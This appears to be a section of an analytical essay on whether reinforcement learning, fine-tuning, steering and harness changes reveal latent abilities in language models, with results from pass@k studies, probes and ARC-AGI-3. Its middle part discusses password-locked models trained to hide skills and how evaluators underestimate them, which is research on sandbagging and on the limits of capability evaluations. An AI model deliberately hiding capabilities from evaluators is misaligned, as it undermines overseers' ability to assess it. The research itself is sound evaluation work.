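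| Omni-MATH, held-out set (Yue and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| | after 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| | after 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |
| AIME 2022–2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 61.6 |
| | after training | 19.8 | 61.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 68.3 |
| | after training | 28.3 | 66.8 |

Training can improve a model's first attempts while reducing the number of problems it ever solves. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. It scores 10% at k = 1 and practically 100% at k = 256. If training lifts one problem's success rate to 90% and drops the other's to zero, the model scores 45% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 256. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain the crossing curves this way. Training maximises the average reward, which can rise while performance on some problems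 gets worse.

Lucky guesses may account for part of the base models' recovery. Zhang and colleagues graded only final answers, and uniform guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems at k = 256. The base model also gave more distinct answers in 16 attempts (9.4, against 8.0 after training), so it had more chances to hit the right number by accident. But guessing probably doesn't explain all of the recovery, since Yue and colleagues saw a similar crossing after removing the guessable AIME problems, and also in programming, where guessing hardly works.

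The case for elicitation is strong on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, and right afterward. The base model solved every problem within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues from internal measurements that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's outputs but not its representations of arithmetic errors.

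Zhang and colleagues then examined which parts of an answer the training had changed. They ran the base and trained 4-billion-weight models side by side and let the base model write, except where the two disagreed about the most likely next token. In those places, about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice. This raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate another of the trained model's habits, lowered the score to 4.5%, apparently because the word helps only where there is something to reconsider.

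The base model could do nearly all of the writing once the trained model had made a few decisions for it. This fits the elicitation view, but a model that needs help with one choice in 25 still lacks some of the trained model's ability. Together, the two models solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, six percentage points more than the trained model alone, so training had taught it useful choices even though its own coverage hadn't grown. Zhang and colleagues add that a finite number of samples doesn't reveal every solution a model could generate.

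### The evidence for new ability

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. Cai and colleagues summarise its claim as being that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, however, pass@256 kept falling as training went on. But that run used only one training recipe, and they left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

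Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism for such an expansion. They invented four small algebraic systems so that the problems could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, each element is three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding letter positions and wrapping round after Z. They used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations in a row. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts, and its average success rate on the problems it solved was about 60%.

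The proposed explanation is that small improvements in each step multiply. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five in 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it completes them in 17%. The log-odds formula does not account for this because it treats every question separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on single steps can therefore make a long solution likely even though the model never produced that solution during training.

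Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, but I would hesitate over their example, because a success rate of 0.24% gives no successes in 128 attempts about three times in four, but at least one success in 1,000 attempts 91% of the time. An evaluator who made 1,000 attempts would have called the same ability latent. After k failures and no successes, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/k, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts. In the earlier example, where reward raised the rate of an answer from 0.1% to 96%, 128 samples taken beforehand would miss that answer nearly nine times in ten.

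Cai and colleagues targeted the unsolved problems. They sampled each of five models 256 times per training problem to find ten problems it could barely solve and ten just beyond its reach. They fine-tuned the model on a few worked solutions to these problems from a teacher, then applied reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. On AIME and an easier maths benchmark, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

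This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions gave the models outside information. The totals also imply that the models could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before. The starting scores look low as well. Cai and colleagues report a pass@256 of 23% for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME and 12% on the 2025 one, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 68% from the base version of that model over four years of the competition. The two groups may not have started from the same version, but a gap this large suggests that the test conditions lowered the scores in one of the studies. If so, some of the gain could be ability the models already had.

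In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu's experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but were never trained on the two combined. None solved any of 150 mixed problems, with 64 attempts at each.

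After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, while Gemma-3-1B solved 48% of the problems on the first attempt. According to the training logs, Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which was apparently enough for the reward to improve its performance. An evaluator who looked only at results on the 150 test problems before this training would have put all three models in the same class.

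Showing a model mixed examples before reinforcement learning changed the outcome again. After 100 examples, reinforcement learning took Qwen3-1.7B from 6% to 45% at k = 1 and from 18% to 48% at k = 64, which looks like new ability. After 300 examples, the model began at 75% at k = 1 and 89% at k = 64, and most of its gain came at k = 1, which looks like reweighting. These are toy problems and very small models, so the percentages won't carry over to frontier systems, but the results show how Yue and colleagues and Wang and colleagues could both have reported their findings correctly.

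### Tasks that are hard to check or repeat

All these experiments rely on a checker that can identify a correct answer. Maths problems have answer keys and programs have tests, but measuring a model's pass@256 on legal memos would require a lawyer to read 256 memos for every question. A correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts is also of little use to a user without a checker, and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, would normally discard it. Rare successes are valuable when a good checker exists. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, so training that makes a model stop solving those problems can make it worse for such uses even as its first attempts improve. Its evidence comes from one model family and two maths benchmarks.

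Long tasks are even harder to test this way. The chance of finishing shrinks with every step that can go wrong, so a model that handles each part of a project fairly well may never complete the whole in any practical number of attempts. Aschenbrenner estimates that months of work correspond to several million tokens, so 256 attempts would take around a billion. Many projects also can't be restarted from the same point. An agent that emails a customer or changes a live database alters the conditions for its next attempt, so an evaluator who wants independent samples has to build a copy of the whole environment and reset it every time.

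## Light training and internal measurements as tests

Repeated sampling finds an ability only if it shows up by chance in at least one attempt. An evaluator who has the weights can also train the model a little and see whether the ability appears, or measure what happens inside the network.

### What a few examples can teach

If a model fails at a task but succeeds after light training on a handful of worked examples, and the skill involves far more than those examples could teach, the model probably had the skill already. Similarly, someone who can translate whole newspapers after seeing one translated sentence must have already known the language, because one sentence cannot teach it.

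Picking one procedure out of a thousand that a model already has takes about ten bits of information, the amount in ten coin tosses, and a single worked solution can easily supply that much. Building the procedure from nothing would usually take far more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first case with the question "What is 2 + 2?" Acceptable replies include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind the user wants.

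They also propose a way to measure how much a model took in from its training data. The evaluator records the model's loss on each training answer just before the model trains on it, adds up these losses, and subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of new questions:

excess description length = total loss during the first pass − n × final test loss

The loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a model that guesses among four options loses 2 bits per question. Suppose two models each train on 100 such questions and both end with a test loss of 0.1 bits. At that final rate, 100 questions would add up to 10 bits, and the excess is whatever a model loses beyond that during training. One model loses 2 bits on each of the first five questions and 0.1 on each of the rest, for a total of 19.5 and an excess of 9.5. The other improves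 steadily from 2 bits to 0.1, for a total of 105 and an excess of 95. The second model took in ten times as much from the examples, so it's much more likely that the training taught it something.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text, which is too little to contain much mathematics or programming.

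Learning a task from a few examples doesn't by itself show that a model already had the skill, though. In Qu's experiment, 300 examples were enough to get a small model to combine two operations on digits it already knew, but the combined rule is so short that the examples could have taught it. Light training cannot easily distinguish a model that has a skill from one that has all the component skills and needs a little practice combining them.

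Evaluators should therefore also test the model on parts of the skill that the examples left out. Suppose a skill has 50 separate parts and each example covers one of them, chosen at random. It takes about 225 examples on average to see every part at least once. If a model masters all 50 parts after five examples, it can have learned at most five of those parts from the examples.

It also helps to train a comparison model that is known to lack the skill on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, either the examples taught the skill or the test was measuring something easier, often the answer format. A model may know the right answers but lose marks because it doesn't write "The answer is X", which it can learn to do almost at once. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

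### Skills hidden behind a password

Researchers usually don't know beforehand whether a model has a latent ability, so they can't check whether light training is an accurate test for it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding skills that they knew the models had. They trained each model to answer well when a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") appeared at both the start and end of the prompt. With a wrong password or none, the model had to imitate the answers of a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and compared the results with what the same models could do when given it.

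| Task | Locked model | Problems in the dataset | Good demonstrations needed | Result, compared with using the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 3,837 | often one | close |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 12,500 | often one | close |
| Explaining a bug in a program | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 3,726 | often one for most of the gain | clearly lower |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | 15,439 | a few hundred | close |

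On the tasks that call for a written solution, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the exam questions needed more demonstrations because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information. This fits the information argument, since 300 answers with four options each carry at most 600 bits, while a single program may be hundreds of tokens long. The demonstrations were probably also the reason the model fell short at explaining bugs. When the researchers used explanations written by their own strongest model, the locked model came very close to its full ability.

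The demonstrations also restored skills they didn't cover. Training on one area of maths fully restored the others. When a model was locked on both maths and programming, demonstrations of one restored the other, even when each had its own password. However, separate passwords made the locks weaker, so those models were partly unlocked before the test began. Transfer between exam subjects was more uneven.

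Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the answers wrong, the locked models did better than Llama but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. An evaluator with only Llama's solutions would have badly underestimated these models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

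Reinforcement learning with a checker and no good demonstrations recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and so rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward.

These experiments mainly measure how often light training fails to reveal a skill the model has. They provide less evidence about the opposite mistake, where an evaluator credits a model with a skill that the examples have just taught it. Some evidence on this comes from Pythia-1B, which remained very bad at maths even after the researchers trained it to imitate the strong models' answers to 1,250 problems, a tenth of the maths set. A single demonstration is therefore very unlikely to have taught the locked model maths, although Pythia is smaller and may learn more slowly.

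On two of the four tasks, the locked models improved slightly even when they trained on the weak model's own answers, which contained nothing better to learn from. This suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile, and that part of the recovery may have come from training disturbing the lock, regardless of what the demonstrations contained. The effect was far too small to explain the main results.

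### Hidden skills and unfinished ones

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested models with deliberately hidden skills, and fine-tuning again recovered those skills best.

When forecasters say that today's models have latent abilities, they usually mean abilities that nobody hid on purpose and that may never have worked properly. A password-locked model, by contrast, has practised the complete skill, because its training rewarded good answers whenever the password was present. Fine-tuning only has to break the simple rule that makes the model use the skill when it sees the password. If pretraining left an ability half finished, there may be no complete procedure to switch on.

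Greenblatt and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less "salient", meaning less likely to appear relative to everything else the model could do, and that a model may never produce the good behaviour, which would leave reinforcement learning nothing to reward. They also tested whether locking a finished model makes it too easy to unlock. They trained small networks of 18 million weights to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned all the functions before being locked, while others trained with the lock from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still not many.

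Even those networks had practised the full skill with the password, so the experiment can't show how a partly learned skill would behave. A large gain from a few examples is good evidence that a model already had most of an ability. How much a failure shows depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Good demonstrations are easy to get for school mathematics, but hardly any exist for month-long projects, and there may be none for skills that exceed what people can do. Failing to bring out such an ability would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

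### Token probabilities and prompted answers

An evaluator can also skip training and read the probabilities the model assigns to words, as Hu and Frank did with their pairs of sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that tracks agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If it could report its own predictions perfectly, it would give the same answer when asked which word is most likely to come next.

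*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares word probabilities read directly from six models with the models' answers to prompts. Three of the models were from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In one task the models had to complete sentences from recent news articles. In another they had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less the prompted answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the underlying linguistic knowledge.

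They tested only prompts without worked examples. They also left out chat models, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide token probabilities for them. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens for one of its other models too. Outside researchers therefore often can't use this method on the systems that forecasters argue about. The method is also hard to apply to larger skills. Comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" can reveal knowledge of grammar, but no such comparison would show whether a model can run a software project.

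### Probes and the problem of who did the work

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared all three methods on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, using pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the prompted models 56.1%, where guessing would score about 50%. Direct probabilities generally scored in between. Chat versions answered prompted questions about grammar better than base versions did, but the probes scored about the same on both. He, Nie and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions)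 mostly improved the models' use of grammatical knowledge they already had.

The comparison favours the probes, so it is weaker evidence for latent ability than it looks. Each probe was trained on labelled sentences from the same kind of test, while the prompted model got a question with no examples. Some of the difference between 56% and 97% may therefore come from what the probe learned in training. He and colleagues go too far in suggesting that probes could serve as a reliable ground truth for a model's linguistic competence.

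A probe can learn the task itself because activations often preserve most of the input. Given the activations for "23 + 34", a powerful enough probe could recover the digits and do the sum, even if the language model had never added anything. A probe can also take the easier route of memorising answers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model had computed about the sentence.

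Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word a random label, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learned labels they had just made up, so a high score must come from the probe memorising them. They call the difference between the probe's scores on the real task and this control task selectivity.

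On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a simple linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and matched the random labels with 71.2% accuracy. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe can memorise nearly all the random labels, which its part-of-speech accuracy alone doesn't show. Shrinking its extra layer from 1,000 units to ten cut its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% but reduced its accuracy on parts of speech by only a tenth of a point. The random labels also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second had a larger gap between the two accuracies, perhaps because the identity of each word was easier to read from the first.

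He and colleagues used a different check, replacing each sentence's activations with a random vector. This detects a probe that does well because sentences are repeated. It cannot detect a probe that works out the grammar itself from the real words, because a random vector contains no information about those words.

Control tasks can mislead as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although its other tests pointed the opposite way. Success on random labels depends partly on the model, not only on the probe as the method assumes, because memorising is easier when word identities are easy to read from the activations.

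The best control depends on the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had clearly found something besides position, since all 50 beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

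A model may be unable to use information that a probe finds in its activations, because the later layers of the network may ignore the activations the probe reads. Suppose a probe can tell from a coding agent's activations that the agent is about to repeat a command that has already failed. The agent may still repeat it, because nothing in the network turns that information into a different action. A developer could connect the probe to the harness and have the harness block the command, but then the harness would be supplying part of the ability.

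### Steering a model from inside

Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out whether they affect what it does. Steering does this by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used steering to move abilities from one model to another. They propose the Master Key Hypothesis, that capabilities correspond to directions that a linear map can carry between models. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

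In one experiment, they gave a source model each question with two prompts, one asking only for the answer and one encouraging step-by-step reasoning. For each question, they took the difference between the activations at the end of the two prompts, then combined these differences into one direction per layer. They fitted a map from the source model's activations to a target model's, and added the mapped directions to the target's activations while it responded to the answer-only prompt. The table gives the percentage of grade-school maths problems that each base model solved.

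| Target model | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Answer-only prompt with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.8 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.1 |

On harder competition problems, steering raised Qwen1.5-7B's score from 8.0% to 20.1%, while the step-by-step prompt raised it to 17.9%. The steered models also wrote longer answers. In these cases, steering helped about as much as adding one sentence to the prompt. It's still useful evidence because the direction is the same for every question and so cannot contain the answer to any of them, which means the target model had to solve the problems itself.

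A second experiment is more informative because all the models already had step-by-step prompts. The direction came from the difference between Qwen3-4B before and after post-training. Adding it to the 14-billion-weight base model raised its score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%. Balasubramanian and colleagues stress that this beats the post-trained 14B model, which scored 67.8%. But the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test, so the post-trained 14B model seems to have done unusually badly and is a poor basis for comparison. The average gain over four maths tests, 6.4 percentage points, is a fairer summary. When the same procedure was used to steer the 4B model with a direction from the 14B one, its average fell by about half a point.

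The steered models also began their answers with a narrower range of words, which fits the view that post-training partly reweights what a model could already produce. But the procedure had some outside help, because the researchers chose the steering strength and several other settings by testing combinations on a separate set of problems.

Steering can also fail to reveal an ability the model has. A skill may not correspond to a single direction, or the researchers may have extracted a bad one. With OLMo-2-7B, a direction from a model with 1 billion weights raised the score on the grade-school problems from 10.0% to 63.4%, but a direction from a 13-billion-weight model raised it only to 36.1%. An evaluator who tried only the second direction would have underestimated what the model could do.

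The case for a missing capability is stronger when several methods fail together. Neither prompting nor steering helped Gemma-2-2B much, though both worked well on the larger model in the same family. The post-trained version of the small model did far better, so Balasubramanian and colleagues think the model learned step-by-step reasoning largely in post-training. They admit that their definitions don't fully explain the results, since this simple skill transferred badly to Gemma while more advanced mathematics transferred to Qwen3. For Gemma-2-2B, at least, the evidence favours a missing capability that ordinary post-training could supply.

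## Changing the harness or supplying part of the task

Fine-tuning, probing and steering need access to a model's weights or activations, which outside evaluators rarely get for the best systems. These evaluators can still change the harness around the model, such as its tools or memory, and measure the effect on the score. The weights stay the same, so the model cannot have learned anything between the two runs. But the new harness may have done part of the task, so evaluators have to check what it added before crediting the model with the gain.

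### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They defined a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. For example, a search tool has a gain of six if it raises a model's score from 40% to 55% and the model would need six times the training compute to score 55% without it. They reviewed published results on tools, prompting, harnesses, fine-tuning and methods for choosing among several answers. Most of the techniques had a gain above five and some above twenty, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

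Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and the group ran no experiments of its own. The scale also fails when extra pretraining barely helps. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, base models in March 2026 still did poorly on the foundation's original puzzles, which reasoning models now solve almost completely. If no realistic amount of pretraining would give the same score, the scale can't assign the gain a useful value. A large gain may also come from work done by the tool, such as a calculator, rather than by the model. More recent evidence comes from comparing one model's scores in two harnesses.

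### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player has to experiment to work out what the objects do and guess what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

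The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

Reasoning doesn't count as an action. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the formula limits the credit for beating the human. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

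A model could therefore score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or by playing some games perfectly and failing the others, so the score isn't the percentage of games solved. The foundation uses 55 private games for its official scores. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

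In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a best score on these 55 games of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts, so it's fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
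|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little. The columns differ by more than 35 points at every setting, probably mostly because of games that Astra failed to finish in the Standard harness. Across these games and the 25 public ones, Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses in 167 of 480 cases. It solved nearly everything in the Provider Adapter harness, so most of the other 313 cases must include a failure in the Standard harness.

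The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI built for its own service. One keeps the model's private reasoning, the hidden text it writes before replying, from one request to the next. The other, compaction, condenses a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize mentions no hints about the games, and by default it gives models neither web search nor a tool for running code.

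OpenAI had already explained why these features might matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, which examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Turning on both features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth of the previous amount.

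### Whether the harness released the ability or supplied it

Astra was arguably hobbled without the Provider Adapter harness, which only preserved work the model had already done. Nobody told Astra the rules. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that discards it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. The human players also kept their memories between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

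TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. On this view, good note-taking is part of the ability, and OpenAI's software did some of it for the model. The boundary between model and system matters here because Astra's weights alone have no memory between requests.

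The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. The results are strong evidence that Astra could work out unfamiliar games, because the Provider Adapter harness contained no rules or solutions. They also show that Astra was much worse at choosing what to write down for later. It kept notes in its own compact code, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves, but the notes evidently left out things it needed.

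To find out which feature helped, evaluators would need an ablation, in which they remove one component at a time and measure the loss. This would take four runs with the same games and reasoning effort: one with neither feature, one with each feature alone, and one with both. OpenAI and ARC Prize published only the combined effect. If preserving the private reasoning produced nearly the whole gain alone, that would support the view that the Standard harness had held Astra back by discarding its work. If compaction did, the interpretation would depend on whether Astra wrote the summaries or separate software chose what to keep. The features might also work mainly in combination. If each added five points alone and the two together added 36, it would make no sense to divide the credit between them.

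The Provider Adapter harness added 61.5 points to Astra's score even with no reasoning effort, a setting that presumably left little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the conversation may therefore have mattered more than preserved reasoning, at least at that setting. In the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with no effort than with low effort, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness could carry forward.

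Ablations can also show that a component does nothing useful. ARC Prize (2026) describes a competition entry whose best run came with all of its developer's extra components switched off.

Newer models reach similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 can only be the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may come from similar conditions. These scores show that several companies' systems can solve the games, but not how well the newer models would do with only their own notes.

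### Supplying correct intermediate steps

An evaluator can also keep the harness the same and give the model part of the answer. Suppose a model puts events seen by several cameras in the wrong order. It may reason badly about time, or it may have misjudged where a camera was pointing and reasoned correctly from that mistake. Telling it the camera's direction would help show which explanation is right.

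Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, turned this idea into a systematic test for models that handle images and video as well as text. They broke ten tasks into 46 steps and recorded which steps depended on which others. They then tested twelve models on each step under three conditions. For a step X that depends on earlier steps, they define

natural capability: NC(X) = P(model solves X, given no help)

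intrinsic capability: IC(X) = P(model solves X, given correct answers to the earlier steps)

resilience capability: RC(X) = P(model solves X, given incorrect answers to the earlier steps)

The failure rate without help then splits into two parts:

1 − NC = (IC − NC) + (1 − IC)

The first part is the share of attempts that fail but would succeed with correct earlier answers, which Hu and colleagues call cascading errors. The second is the share that would fail even with those answers.

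In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model solved a six-step task 27% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct answer to only the second step. This help removed (0.65 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or 52%, of the failures, a fraction the researchers call the second step's sufficiency score. The model's accuracy was lowest on the fifth step, so a developer who looked only for the weakest step would have worked on the wrong one.

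The table gives averages over the twelve models for steps that depend on earlier ones.

| Kind of step | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability | Failures that remain with correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 49% |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.56 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.46 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Cognitive reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 46% |

The models did worst on cognitive reasoning when working without help, but when given correct earlier answers, they did better on it than on spatial or temporal reasoning, where most of the failures remained. The four best models had similar intrinsic capability on cognitive steps (0.80 to 0.83), so much of the difference in their ordinary scores came from earlier mistakes. Supplying the single most useful answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of them.

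The incorrect answers made all twelve models worse at perception and spatial reasoning, but made ten of them better at cognitive reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can act as a scaffold, presumably because it shows the model which questions to consider. In one long series of positions and actions, a wrong answer to the previous step raised success at choosing an action by 12 points at the start and by 30 points from the fourteenth step onward. By then, a correct answer helped no more than a wrong one.

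Some of the gain on cognitive steps may therefore come from the researchers having divided up the problem for the model. The correct answers also had an advantage in presentation, because they could come with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while the wrong ones were only text. Intrinsic capability also depends on how the researchers divided the problem. If they overlooked an earlier step that the model gets wrong, the resulting failures will look like a lack of the later ability.

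A cascading error doesn't show that the model was hobbled. Supplying the correct answer to one step can show which step the model fails at, but not how hard that failure would be to fix. One of the tasks, for example, is to add up the numbers on some dice. If a model fails alone but succeeds when it is given the number on each die, it can add but can't reliably read the dice. The evaluator would have to test the reading step separately to find out whether a clearer image or a better prompt would let the model do it.

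### How to read a gain from a harness

An evaluator should start by checking a harness for task-specific knowledge, to tell whether it lets a model use an ability it already has or contains the solution. The ARC Prize Foundation published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Any model would get the same score with it, so the score doesn't measure what the model can do. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet similarly rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer.

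General tools are harder to judge. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the SDK's developers at Strands Agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with tools for searching files and running code. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. ARC Prize attributes its own results from a similar set-up to the model and its tools together. Strands Agents compares its score with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the official score came from the 55 hidden games, while Strands Agents apparently used the 25 public ones. It offers no independent check of its result.

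Another test is whether the gain carries over to tasks the harness's designers hadn't seen. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that such harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. But the researchers had worked with neither game, so the harness seems to have transferred to one and failed on the other. It probably contained a strategy that suits some games, which Opus 4.6 could follow but hadn't found alone. The Provider Adapter harness passes this test more easily, because OpenAI built its features for ordinary products and they helped Astra across games that outsiders had never seen.

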